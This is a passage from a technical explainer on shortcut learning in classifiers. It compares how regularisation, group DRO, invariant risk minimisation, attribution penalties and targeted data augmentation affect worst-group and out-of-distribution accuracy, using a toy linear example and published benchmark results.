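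Dropout applied to the inputs is another kind of noise. It sets each feature to zero with probability δ and otherwise divides it by 1 − δ, which keeps its average the same. The variance this adds is δ/(1 − δ) times the square of the feature, so it is nine times as large for the wall as for the coin. That is the penalty with k = 9, so light dropout on both features brings the two answers to 0.5 each. It removes the wall's size advantage without favouring the coin. If the larger feature had been the intended one, the same dropout would have done harm. *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (2022) describes this risk in linear models, where randomly masking inputs can erase differences in scale that were helping the model to generalise.

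### What the developer has to know

Each remedy works only if the developer knows which feature is the intended one. Applied to the wrong feature, it works just as well in the wrong direction:

| Remedy | Aimed correctly: answers for coin alone, wall alone | Aimed at the wrong feature: answers for coin alone, wall alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty 100 times heavier on one weight | 0.92, 0.08 | 0.00, 1.00 |
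| Copies with one feature erased and the label kept | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Starting weight already on one feature | 0.91, 0.09 | 0.01, 0.99 |

All six models have perfect scores on the original held-out test. The correct answers are 1 and 0, but this can't be determined from the original data. The developer has to know it some other way, such as by understanding what the game is about.

Augmentation also uses that knowledge differently from the other two remedies. The picture with the erased wall adds a fact that the data lacked, that the answer is still 1 without the wall, which reduces the set of perfect fits to a single point. A vanishing penalty or a different start leaves that set unchanged and only affects which of its members the model learns. Once the erased copy is in the training data, the model therefore ends at (1, 0) even if it started at (0, 0.3) or has a vanishing penalty on the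 wrong weight. If a developer mislabels the copies, a good start cannot correct the error, because the model is still trained to fit the false labels.

### What the linear case leaves out

In the example, the coin and the wall always appear together in training. In most real data, the intended feature and the shortcut sometimes appear separately, and then an equal penalty can create a reliance on the shortcut that would otherwise be absent. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analysed linear models in which the label depends only on the intended features, while the shortcut features are imperfectly correlated with them. With no penalty and more examples than weights, the fitted model on average does not use the shortcut. As the penalty rises from zero, the model uses the shortcut more, and given enough data, the penalty with the best held-out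 loss lies in the range where this reliance is still growing. A developer who tunes the penalty on held-out data will therefore get a model that relies partly on the shortcut.

The coin example shows the same effect once the erased copy is included. The data now determine the weights (1, 0), but adding an equal penalty with λ = 1 to the summed loss on the two pictures changes them to about (0.52, 0.14), which raises the answer for the wall alone from 0 to 0.43. Bombari and Mondelli also proved that a very wide network with random, fixed hidden units behaves like a linear model with a positive penalty, even when the developer has set none. Real networks may therefore learn shortcuts that an unpenalised linear model would ignore.

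Hidden layers add a further bias. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, trained models on two correlated features. In some experiments the shortcut predicted the label 85% of the time and the intended feature 90%, but the shortcut's values were 64 times larger. Linear models weighted the two features roughly optimally, since the data were enough to determine the weights. Networks with one hidden ReLU layer relied too much on the larger feature, and deeper networks did so even more.

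Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) showed in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* that the size of the starting weights also matters when a model has more than one layer. The simplest case is a diagonal linear network, which replaces each weight with a product of two trainable numbers, w1 = u1·v1 and w2 = u2·v2. Its predictions are still linear, but training follows a different path. Large starting values lead to the fit with the smallest sum of squares, (0.1, 0.3), while tiny ones lead to the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values, (0, 1/3), which gives the coin zero weight.

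In such networks, pretraining can act as an unequal penalty. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) studies models that keep the first layer from pretraining and have their predictions reset to zero before fine-tuning. In one regime, fine-tuning then picks the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, where each square is divided by the size of the matching pretrained weight. If pretraining left the coin's weight 100 times larger than the wall's, the result is again (0.917, 0.028). In other regimes the same pretraining has no effect, and the model ends at (0.1, 0.3) or (0, 1/3). The regime depends on the scale of the starting weights in each layer, and few developers would think of setting that scale as a decision about shortcuts.

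Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, keep the pretrained predictions instead of resetting them. When the two layers start out almost equal in size, features that the model already uses carry no penalty as long as their weights keep their sign, and new features carry a penalty equal to their absolute weight. A start at (0.9, 0) now leads to (1, 0) rather than (0.91, 0.03), and a start at (0.1, 0) would do the same. What matters is which features the model inherits and with what sign, and the size of the inherited weight hardly matters. A start that uses only the wall also leads to its own solution, (0, 1/3).

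## When does regularisation help, and when does it do harm?

In the two-feature example, an equal penalty on both weights could not make the model rely more on the coin than on the other feature. With deep networks and real photographs, general-purpose regularisation can even increase a model's errors on the examples where the shortcut fails. Whether it helps or harms depends largely on the training objective used with it.

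### What the common methods do

An L2 penalty keeps a network's weights small, which makes it harder for the network to fit individual examples that don't follow the general pattern. Early stopping ends training before the network has fitted the data completely, usually when the error on held-out examples stops falling. Networks tend to learn the strongest patterns first, so stopping early can leave weaker ones unlearned. Dropout randomly switches off units during training, which stops units from depending on particular others.

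These methods don't always narrow the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on new data from the same distribution. Opperman, Bosman and Malan (2026), in *Regularisation in neural networks*, compared common techniques on ten numerical and image datasets. Adding a penalty term improved accuracy only on the numerical datasets, and in many cases regularisation made the network perform worse.

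Those results are averages over all the test examples. If a group g makes up a share p_g of the data and has a gap of δ_g, then

average gap = Σ_g p_g·δ_g.

If a group makes up 1.2% of the data, a 40-point drop in its accuracy from training to testing adds only about half a point to the average drop.

### One penalty, two objectives

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied three datasets in which a shortcut predicts the label for most examples but not for all:

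- Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of each kind appear on the matching background. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land.
- CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell blond hair from dark. The shortcut is gender, since only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.
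- MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in contradictions, so they serve as a shortcut. The smallest group, with 1,521 of 206,175 examples, has such a word in a sentence that the first one implies.

Each combination of a label and a shortcut value forms a group. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, looks for the weights θ that minimise not the average loss but the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

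min_θ max_g E_g[ ℓ(θ; (x, y)) ],

where E_g is the average over the training examples in group g. In practice, the algorithm gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and scales each training step by the weight of the example's group.

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained ResNet-50 models on the images and BERT on the sentences. These are the test accuracies in per cent:

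| Dataset and regularisation | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds, default | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong L2 | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, default | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong L2 | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
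| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, default | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

With default regularisation, switching from ordinary training to group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI, though it helped on Waterbirds. The strong penalty increased λ from 0.0001 to 1 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA. With ordinary training, this cut worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3%, while average accuracy fell by less than two points. On CelebA, average accuracy rose by a point, so a developer who looked only at the average would have counted the penalty as an improvement. With group DRO, the same penalty raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6% on Waterbirds and more than doubled it on CelebA.

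The team also had to lower the learning rate when they raised the penalty, so the changes from the default rows are not due to the penalty alone. But both objectives used the same settings within each row.

Early stopping had the same effect, but stronger. After one pass through the Waterbirds images instead of 300, accuracy on the worst group was 6.7% with ordinary training and 86.0% with group DRO.

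BERT only partly fit the pattern. Sagawa and colleagues tried L2 penalties from 0.01 to 10 on MultiNLI, and worst-group accuracy stayed the same or fell. Stopping training after 3 passes through the data instead of 20 helped, but only with group DRO.

### Why the objective matters

Under default settings, the networks classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly, even in the worst group. A model whose loss is close to zero on every example also has a loss close to zero in every group, so it is nearly optimal for both objectives. But it may have reached that loss by, for instance, using the background to classify most images and memorising the 56 waterbirds on land, which would not help it classify new images of waterbirds on land.

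A strong penalty prevents the network from fitting every training example. Suppose it can learn either the background rule or a rough rule about the birds themselves. The background rule is wrong on only 5% of the images overall, but these include every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. The bird rule is wrong on 8% of the images in every group. Ordinary training selects the background rule because its average error is lower. Group DRO selects the bird rule because its error on the worst group is 8%, compared with 100% for the background rule.

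The training accuracies fit this explanation. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ordinary training got only 35.7% of the worst group's training images right, while group DRO got 97.5%. The penalty also narrowed the generalisation gap within each group, so high training accuracy mostly carried over to the test set.

Arjovsky and colleagues had warned earlier in 2019 that regularisation can also make a model learn a shortcut because the shortcut needs smaller weights, as the wall did in the coin example.

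Even with group DRO and the strong penalty, training and test accuracy differed by 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a tunable constant. A group of 56 images gets five times the adjustment of a group of 1,400. This raised worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA and from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, where average accuracy fell by about three points.

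A simpler alternative is to draw training examples from every group equally often. When the team tuned each method separately, this balanced sampling achieved a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds, against 91.4% for group DRO and 63.7% for ordinary training. So on that dataset, balancing the groups accounts for most of group DRO's improvement over ordinary training. On MultiNLI, balanced sampling reached only 64.8%, below both group DRO (77.7%) and ordinary training (66.4%), apparently because the network concentrated on the rare group at the expense of the others.

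### The price of group labels

Group DRO requires somebody to identify the shortcut in advance and label every training example for it. It can still help when those labels are somewhat inaccurate. In one test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which produced 64 groups. Accuracy in the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they trained with the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training.

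Sagawa and colleagues also used group labels to choose the training settings. They built the Waterbirds validation set so that each kind of bird appeared equally often on land and on water. If it had been as skewed as the training data, it would have contained about 14 waterbirds on land, and misclassifying one would have changed the group's accuracy by seven points. They acknowledge that tuning would be harder and noisier in practice.

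The method also requires at least a few examples in which the shortcut fails, and CoinRun has none.

### Penalising what changes between environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires less information, because the developer only has to know which source, or environment, each example came from, such as the hospital that took an X-ray. In the coloured-digit task described earlier, the two parts of the training data serve as the environments. Minimising the loss in whichever environment has the higher loss would not remove the model's reliance on colour. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this amounts to reweighting the environments, and colour predicts the label better than shape does in any mixture of the two.

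IRM instead penalises a model if its best use of its own output differs between environments. The practical version minimises

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ·( d/dw R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1 )² ],

where R_e(Φ) is the loss of model Φ in environment e, and w is a number that multiplies the model's output. If some other value of w would lower the loss in an environment, the derivative there is not zero and the model pays a penalty.

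To see why this works against colour, write the label, shape and colour as +1 or −1, and use half the squared error as the loss. A model that outputs a times the colour has the derivative

a·(a − c_e),

where c_e is the average product of colour and label, which is 0.6 in the environment where colour matches the label 80% of the time and 0.8 in the one where it matches 90% of the time. No value of a except zero makes both derivatives vanish. For shape the average product is 0.5 in both environments, so a = 0.5 avoids the penalty completely.

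In the experiment, IRM achieved 70.8% accuracy in training and 66.9% on the test with mostly reversed colours, where ordinary training had scored 17.1%.

Small changes to the task can make IRM fail. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) analysed a version in which shape is right 90% of the time and colour is right 80% or 75% of the time, depending on the environment. The penalty applies only when multiplying the model's whole output by a constant would reduce its loss, and here a model that uses both shape and colour can avoid it in both environments. When colour is reversed, that model's loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for the model that uses only shape. All three models would still give the same yes-or-no answers, so in this case the harm is overconfidence. Kamath and colleagues also found that IRM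 is very sensitive to chance variation in finite samples.

The number of environments also matters. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) assumes unlimited data from each environment and proves that, in a linear setting, IRM finds the intended predictor if there are more environments than shortcut features, and otherwise relies on shortcuts. Photographs can have many shortcut features, but datasets rarely come from more than a few sources. For non-linear models, the paper proves that a predictor can come close to satisfying IRM on the training environments but behave like an ordinarily trained one on sufficiently different environments. It does not prove that training would find such a predictor.

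*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tested IRM on another set of coloured digits, using two ways of dividing the data into environments. IRM did no better than ordinary training with either division, while a model given the digits in grey worked perfectly.

### Penalising reliance on marked regions

If a developer can point to the shortcut in the input, the penalty can apply to it directly. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017) introduced a penalty on how strongly a model's output responds to regions that an annotator has marked as irrelevant. In simplified form, the loss for an input x becomes

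ℓ(f(x), y) + λ·‖ m ⊙ ∇f(x) ‖²,

where the mask m is 1 for irrelevant pixels and 0 for relevant ones, ∇f(x) is the slope of the output with respect to each pixel, and ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. This is the deep-network counterpart of the heavier penalty on the wall's weight.

In a deep network, however, the slope can change a lot between two slightly different images. A network can be insensitive to a marked region as it appears in training but respond strongly when that region changes. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, therefore penalise the largest slope within a range of changes to the marked region. Finding the exact maximum is intractable, so they estimate it by sampling changes at random or searching for ones that produce a large slope, or they calculate an upper bound.

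One of their experiments used digits with a grey patch in a corner, whose shade indicated the label in the training data but not in the test data. Worst-group accuracy was 22.4% with ordinary training, 85.4% with the original slope penalty and 94.7% with the upper-bound version. In a real dataset of skin lesions, the shortcut was a coloured patch that appears in about half of the benign images. Worst-group accuracy on that dataset was 51.7%, 63.0% and 71.5% for the same three methods, and 78.2% for the random-sampling version. Results on the real datasets varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of up to 29 points.

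The quality of the masks mattered more than their number. Masks on a fifth of the training examples could be enough, but masks that were too large did the most damage because they also suppressed the intended feature. Ghitu and colleagues also acknowledge that penalising one shortcut may make a model rely more on another, unmarked shortcut.

They also reduced the share of images with masks while leaving the ordinary L2 penalty at full strength, and the worst-group accuracy of every method that used such a penalty hardly changed. They suspect that the L2 penalty produced most of the robustness in much of the earlier work, or was at least necessary for it. If so, a general-purpose penalty can sometimes counter a shortcut even without a worst-group objective, unlike on Waterbirds.

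### Methods that use fewer labels

Most recent work tries to do without group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts methods by whether they use these labels in training, only in validation, or not at all. Comparisons often fail to separate the last two categories. For example, the results table in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) lists the method JTT as using no group labels, but *Discovering Latent Groups* lists it among those that need them for validation.

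ElRep is a general-purpose penalty of this kind. *Elastic Representation* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds on the finding that ordinary training usually learns the intended features as well as the shortcuts, but the final layer gives the shortcuts too much weight. ElRep penalises the outputs of the layer before the final one. One term favours using few independent features, and another makes the network less likely to drop a useful feature because it resembles others.

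Adding ElRep to ordinary training raised worst-group accuracy from 70.0% to 79.8% on Waterbirds and from 45.0% to 52.6% on CelebA. But average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 97.1% to 89.5%, and an ordinary L2 penalty on the final layer achieved almost the same worst-group accuracy there, 78.9%. Wen and colleagues took the figures for ordinary training from earlier papers, so part of the improvement may come from other differences in the setup. They also stopped training when worst-group accuracy peaked on the validation set, which requires group labels. Combined with group DRO, ElRep reached worst-group accuracies of 88.8% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA, so group labels still contributed far more than the penalty on CelebA.

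Group labels allow a more precisely targeted penalty. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate the average internal representation of each group. The difference between the averages for waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water, for instance, gives a direction that represents the background. They penalise the final layer for using that direction, reward it for using the direction that separates the two kinds of bird, and combine both terms with a worst-group loss. The method scored 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA. On MetaShift, another image dataset, it scored 86.7%, compared with 82.6% for ordinary training and 72.1% for ElRep.

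Published results for a single method differ so much that it is hard to say which method is best. Sagawa and colleagues reported 91.4% for group DRO on Waterbirds, while more recent papers report 78.6% (Park and colleagues), 86.7% (Wen and colleagues) and 90.6% (*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, 2026). This 13-point range is much larger than most of the improvements reported for new methods. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) also reports large gaps between its results and published ones, partly because it retrained only the last layer and used a test set with a different composition.

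On the standard image datasets, the best methods that use group labels now exceed 90% accuracy in the worst group. Progress on text has been slower. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic comments, and the shortcut is the mention of a group such as Muslims or women. The best combination that Wen and colleagues tested on it reached 71.7% accuracy in the worst group, about two points more than group DRO alone.

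The hardest version of Waterbirds has no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water in the training data, so there is no minority group for group DRO to upweight. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy above 90% on this version. Its method relies on pretraining a model to ignore backgrounds rather than on a penalty during the final training, and a developer can only do this after recognising the background as the shortcut.

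## When does data augmentation help?

Group DRO can counter a shortcut only if the training data include some examples in which the shortcut fails. If there are none, a developer can sometimes make them, for instance by pasting a waterbird onto a forest background or, in the two-feature example, by erasing the wall.

### Two training objectives

Let T be a collection of transformations that leave the correct label unchanged, such as small rotations or changes of colour. Training with augmentation minimises the average loss over altered copies of each example:

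min_θ E_(x,y) E_t [ ℓ(f_θ(t(x)), y) ], with t drawn at random from T.

T usually includes the transformation that changes nothing, so the model still sees some originals.

A variant keeps the ordinary loss and adds a penalty whenever the model gives different outputs for two versions of the same input:

E[ ℓ(f_θ(x), y) ] + λ·E[ ‖f_θ(t(x)) − f_θ(t′(x))‖² ].

The penalty doesn't involve the label, so developers can also apply it to unlabelled examples. It is useless without the loss, because a model that gives the same answer to everything has a penalty of zero. In the coin example, one version could be the original picture (1, 3) and the other the picture with the wall erased, (1, 0). The outputs then differ by 3·w2, so the penalty is 9λ·w2². Only the weights (1, 0) bring both the loss and the penalty to zero, so any positive λ leads to the model that uses only the coin.

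### What a transformation claims about the world

Using a transformation means assuming that it doesn't change the correct answer. This is true of mirroring a photograph of a cat. But a mirrored handwritten 2 is not a digit, and a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9.

Whether a transformation is valid depends on the task as well as the image. Mirroring a chest X-ray, for example, makes a label such as "collapsed left lung" false. The label "pneumonia" stays true, but the model then trains on images with the heart on the right, which is a real but rare condition.

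### Augmentation aimed at a known shortcut

General-purpose augmentation, such as cropping, rotating or mirroring, is much the same for every image task. Researchers developed most of it to raise held-out accuracy. Targeted augmentation randomises a particular feature that the developer believes is misleading. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on data from several sources, or domains, and tested the models on domains absent from training.

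One dataset consists of wildlife photographs from fixed cameras, with 243 cameras in the training set. All the pictures from one camera have nearly the same background, so a model can learn to associate two particular trees with a species, which doesn't help at any other camera. But the background also shows the habitat, which is useful everywhere because, for example, wild African elephants do not live in Guatemalan forests. Gao and colleagues therefore cut out each animal and pasted it only onto backgrounds from cameras that had also photographed its species.

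The models were scored by F1, which is high only if a model finds most examples of a species and is usually right when it names that species. On new cameras, the average F1 across species was 30.2% without augmentation, 33.3% with the best competing method and 36.5% with the targeted pasting. Pasting animals onto any background scored lower than targeted pasting, at 34.7%, because background sometimes matters.

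The other two datasets gave larger improvements:

- In images of lymph-node tissue from breast cancer patients at three hospitals, the shortcut was the colour of the stain, which differs between hospitals. Randomly varying the stain colour raised tumour-detection accuracy at a new hospital to 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for the best competing method.
- In birdsong from nine microphones, the team pasted calls onto other recordings from the same region and imitated different microphone settings. F1 on new microphones rose from 27.8% to 37.8%. When they pasted calls onto recordings from any region, it was only 33.7%, although the two versions scored almost the same on familiar microphones (75.6% and 76.0%). A held-out test would not have shown which was better.

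Some general-purpose methods helped a little. Others made the results worse, including mixup and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one picture into another. Gao and colleagues suggest that these methods can damage useful features, for instance by blending the shapes of cells.

They explain the pattern with a linear model that has unlimited data from each of D training domains. Let p be the number of features that vary between domains, useful and misleading together, and let C be the extra error of a model that ignores all of them. If D is smaller than p, a model trained without augmentation has an expected extra error of at least

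C·(1 − D/p).

General-purpose augmentation leaves this bound unchanged, since it supplies more examples but no more domains. Randomising all p features gives an extra error of exactly C, however many domains there are. With targeted augmentation, the extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log D)/D. For 5 useful features, 500 misleading ones, 200 domains and the amount of variation used in the team's simulations, the formulas give an extra error of at least 60% of C without augmentation and at most about 6% of C with targeted augmentation. General-purpose augmentation did help when the simulations used only 5,000 examples instead of 100,000, because it stopped the model from memorising individual examples.

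Earlier work on the wildlife data had found a linear relationship between a model's score on familiar cameras (in-distribution) and its score on new ones (out-of-distribution). General-purpose augmentation raised both scores along that line. Targeted augmentation made models score higher on new cameras than their scores on familiar ones would predict, which researchers call effective robustness.

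The benefit was smaller for CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and text. Targeted augmentation raised its accuracy at the new hospital from 96.0% to 97.1% and its F1 on new cameras from 43.5% to 45.5%. Even without augmentation, CLIP did better on both datasets than the team's smaller models did with targeted augmentation.

### Editing text

Text is harder to transform than images, because changing one word can reverse the meaning. Counterfactual editing makes such changes deliberately. Suppose most reviews of horror films in the training data are negative, so that the word "horror" predicts a negative label. An editor changes the negative review "a dreadful horror film" to "a superb horror film" and relabels it as positive. Both reviews contain "horror", so a model can't use that word to tell them apart.

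If a linear model scores a review by adding up a weight for each word, the difference between the two scores is

w_superb − w_dreadful.

The words that the two reviews share appear with both labels, so they don't help the model tell the reviews apart. This holds even for shortcuts that the editor never noticed, whereas a developer who erases a wall has to know what to erase. But the pair doesn't teach the model to use other important words that the editor left alone. A reviewer might show dislike by mentioning the clock on the cinema wall, and a model trained on many pairs like the one above could learn to rely only on adjectives and miss it. Editors also have to write every pair by hand or check the ones a program writes.

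This changes the label, so strictly it is not augmentation as defined above. The label-preserving counterpart would replace "man" with "woman" in a sentence whose label does not depend on gender.

### Restyled photographs and the preference for texture

The best-known attempt to remove a shortcut by augmentation concerns texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested people and convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a type of image classifier, on 1,280 images they had made in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 96% of people's matched the shape, compared with 22% for ResNet-50, a CNN.

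The team then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from about 79,000. The outlines mostly survive, but brushwork unrelated to the label replaces the fur or skin. This removed much of the information that small patches carry about the label. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ordinary photographs, but for only 10.0% of restyled ones when trained on restyled images. ResNet-50 trained on the restyled images chose the shape in 81% of the cases where shape and texture conflicted.

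Training on ordinary and restyled images together also made ResNet-50 much more accurate on 13 of 15 kinds of corrupted photograph, including ones with snow, random noise and JPEG compression. A standard measure of error on such photographs fell from 76.7 to 69.3. Geirhos and colleagues attributed the improvement to the network's reliance on shape, because noise and weather spoil textures more easily than outlines.

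Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, tested that explanation on 20 ImageNet classes by adding different kinds of altered images to a smaller network's training data. One kind was edge maps, which resemble line drawings and contain shape but no texture.

| Images added to the ordinary photographs | Conflict images classified by shape, out of 100 | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
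| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11 | 64.7% |
| Photographs in painting styles | 34 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 62.0% |
| Edge maps in painting styles | 55 | 71.8% |
| Restyled edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 79.0% |

Adding edge maps to the training data made the network rely more on shape than adding restyled photographs did, but left it slightly less robust than adding no images. The most robust network relied comparatively little on shape. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles produced the robustness and that the reliance on shape was a by-product. Styles taken from other photographs worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings.

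In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) reached a similar conclusion from a larger comparison of 48 ResNet-50 models that differed only in how they were trained. No single preference, whether for shape or for coarse or fine detail, predicted how well a model generalised overall. The only regular pattern for shape was that models with a stronger shape preference were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

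The original diagnosis of texture bias is now in dispute. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture and colour separately instead of setting them against each other, and found that CNNs rely mainly on local shapes. Models for medical images relied more on colour, and models for aerial and satellite images more on texture. So restyling worked, but probably not for the reason its designers gave, and models in other fields may rely on different shortcuts.

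### Shifts that nobody planned for

Some evidence supports the common objection that augmentation protects only against changes that resemble the transformation. Geirhos and colleagues report that networks trained on one kind of distortion generally do not become robust to others. Their network trained only on images restyled as paintings also did worse on blurred photographs than the one trained on ordinary images, perhaps because paintings are full of sharp edges and the network had learned to rely on them.

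Restyling images as paintings helped with snow, even though a painting does not look much like a photograph of a snowstorm. Augmentation seems to help when the transformation disrupts the same features that the later change will disrupt. Brushwork and snow both spoil fine texture, so a network that has learned not to rely on it is prepared for either.

Mai and Hall (2025), in *Noise Injection*, tested whether a simple transformation, adding random noise to training images, helps a classifier at new hospitals, where images differ for many reasons. They trained the classifier to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonia on 509 chest X-rays from one Spanish medical network, and tested it on 849 X-rays from four sources in the United States and Germany. They used four kinds of noise that resemble faults in recording, sending or storing images. Averaged over 31 seeds, accuracy at the new hospitals rose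 from 71.4% to 79.2%, while accuracy on held-out Spanish images stayed at 77%. AUC rose from 0.827 to 0.879 at the new hospitals and fell from 0.886 to 0.858 on the Spanish images.

Mai and Hall mainly measure the gap between the two settings, which can be misleading. For the share of COVID-19 cases that the model recognised, the gap more than doubled, from 4.6 to 11.2 points, even though that share rose slightly at the new hospitals. The gap widened because the share fell from 77.8% to 72.5% on the Spanish images, so the model missed more patients with COVID-19 there.

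Noise still helped, but much less, when the COVID-19 images came from one medical network and the pneumonia images from an unrelated one, and a large gap remained. Any trace of an image's source then predicts the diagnosis, and noise evidently did not hide enough of those traces.

### Malicious network traffic

In *Frequency-Domain Mixing Data Augmentation for Malicious Traffic Detection*, Yan, Lang and Li (2026) first looked for shortcuts in two standard datasets of internet traffic. In one of them, three consecutive packets of 60, 182 and 60 bytes were enough to find 89% of the traffic from hijacked computers. Of the traffic with this pattern, 93% was malicious, but a single lost packet would break the pattern.

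Their transformation treats the sequence of packet sizes as a wave. A Fourier transform splits it into slow trends and rapid fluctuations, and the method combines the trends of one connection with the fluctuations of another that has the same label. For two connections with different labels, it uses mixup instead. Yan and colleagues claim that the slow trends determine whether traffic is malicious. They tested this first by training networks on each part separately, and the networks trained on slow trends consistently did better on unfamiliar traffic.

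One experiment trained models on traffic from two servers and two attack tools, then tested them on two other servers and a third tool. Augmentation raised a transformer's F1 score from 56.9% to 91.4%, while the best competing augmentation reached 80.1%. It also raised the share of harmless connections that the transformer flagged, from 0.4% to 1.1%. That would mean many more false alarms on a network where nearly all traffic is harmless, although a developer can reduce them by raising the alarm threshold.

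The hardest test used training data from 2017 and test data from a different network in 2018. Without augmentation, several models detected nothing. The new method raised one of them to an F1 of 49.6%, but others still detected nothing. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when the slow trends themselves change. Augmentation does not help when the features it protects, such as these trends, are the ones that shift.

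### What augmentation costs on familiar data

If a transformation destroys a feature that helps predict labels in the training distribution, the held-out score should fall, as it did when the coloured digits were shown in grey. ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 76.1% after training on such photographs and 60.2% after training only on restyled ones. Training on both made the network more robust to snow and noise, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 74.6%, about a point and a half lower than after training on those alone. When Geirhos and colleagues then fine-tuned that network on ordinary photographs, its accuracy rose to 76.7%, slightly above the original.

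In the traffic study, F1 on familiar data often fell by less than three points. For the transformer just described, it fell by 0.3 points. A small convolutional network on another dataset lost more than nine points, from 95.7% to 86.2%. On the real-world traffic, several models improved on familiar data too. Gao and colleagues' targeted pasting also raised F1 on familiar cameras, from 46.5% to 50.2%. There is no fixed trade-off between held-out scores and generalisation. Removing a shortcut does not always lower the held-out score, and a lower score does not prove that the shortcut has gone.

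A further drawback appears when a model receives an input that belongs to none of its classes. Detecting such inputs is a different skill from classifying familiar objects under new conditions. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detection methods on 56 ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet with different recipes, many of them based on augmentation. Up to the standard recipe's accuracy of 76.2%, more accurate models tended to be better at detection. Above that, detection became slightly worse as accuracy rose, though the correlation was very weak (−0.08).

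Heavy regularisation, including mixup and CutMix, narrowed the range of the models' highest scores, so the scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlapped more. The effect depended strongly on the detection method. A developer who changes the augmentation should therefore retest the detector, even if accuracy has improved.

### Altering the validation data as well

An altered example with a known label is as useful for testing as for training. The developer applies the transformation to the validation data and measures

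E_(x,y) E_t [ ℓ(f(t(x)), y) ].

In the coin example, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1/3) and (0.1, 0.3) all have zero loss on the original held-out pictures. On copies with the wall erased and the labels unchanged, they output 1, 0 and 0.1, so their squared errors are 0, 1 and 0.81.

Real models that perform equally well on the original data can differ in the same way when the data is altered. All of Mummadi and colleagues' networks were about 87% accurate on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy on corrupted photographs ranged from 62% to 79%. Yan and colleagues studied a published traffic detector that had an F1 of 94.9% and used the duration of a connection and two technical details of how it was set up and recorded. When they altered or removed those features, the detector's F1 fell below 50%.

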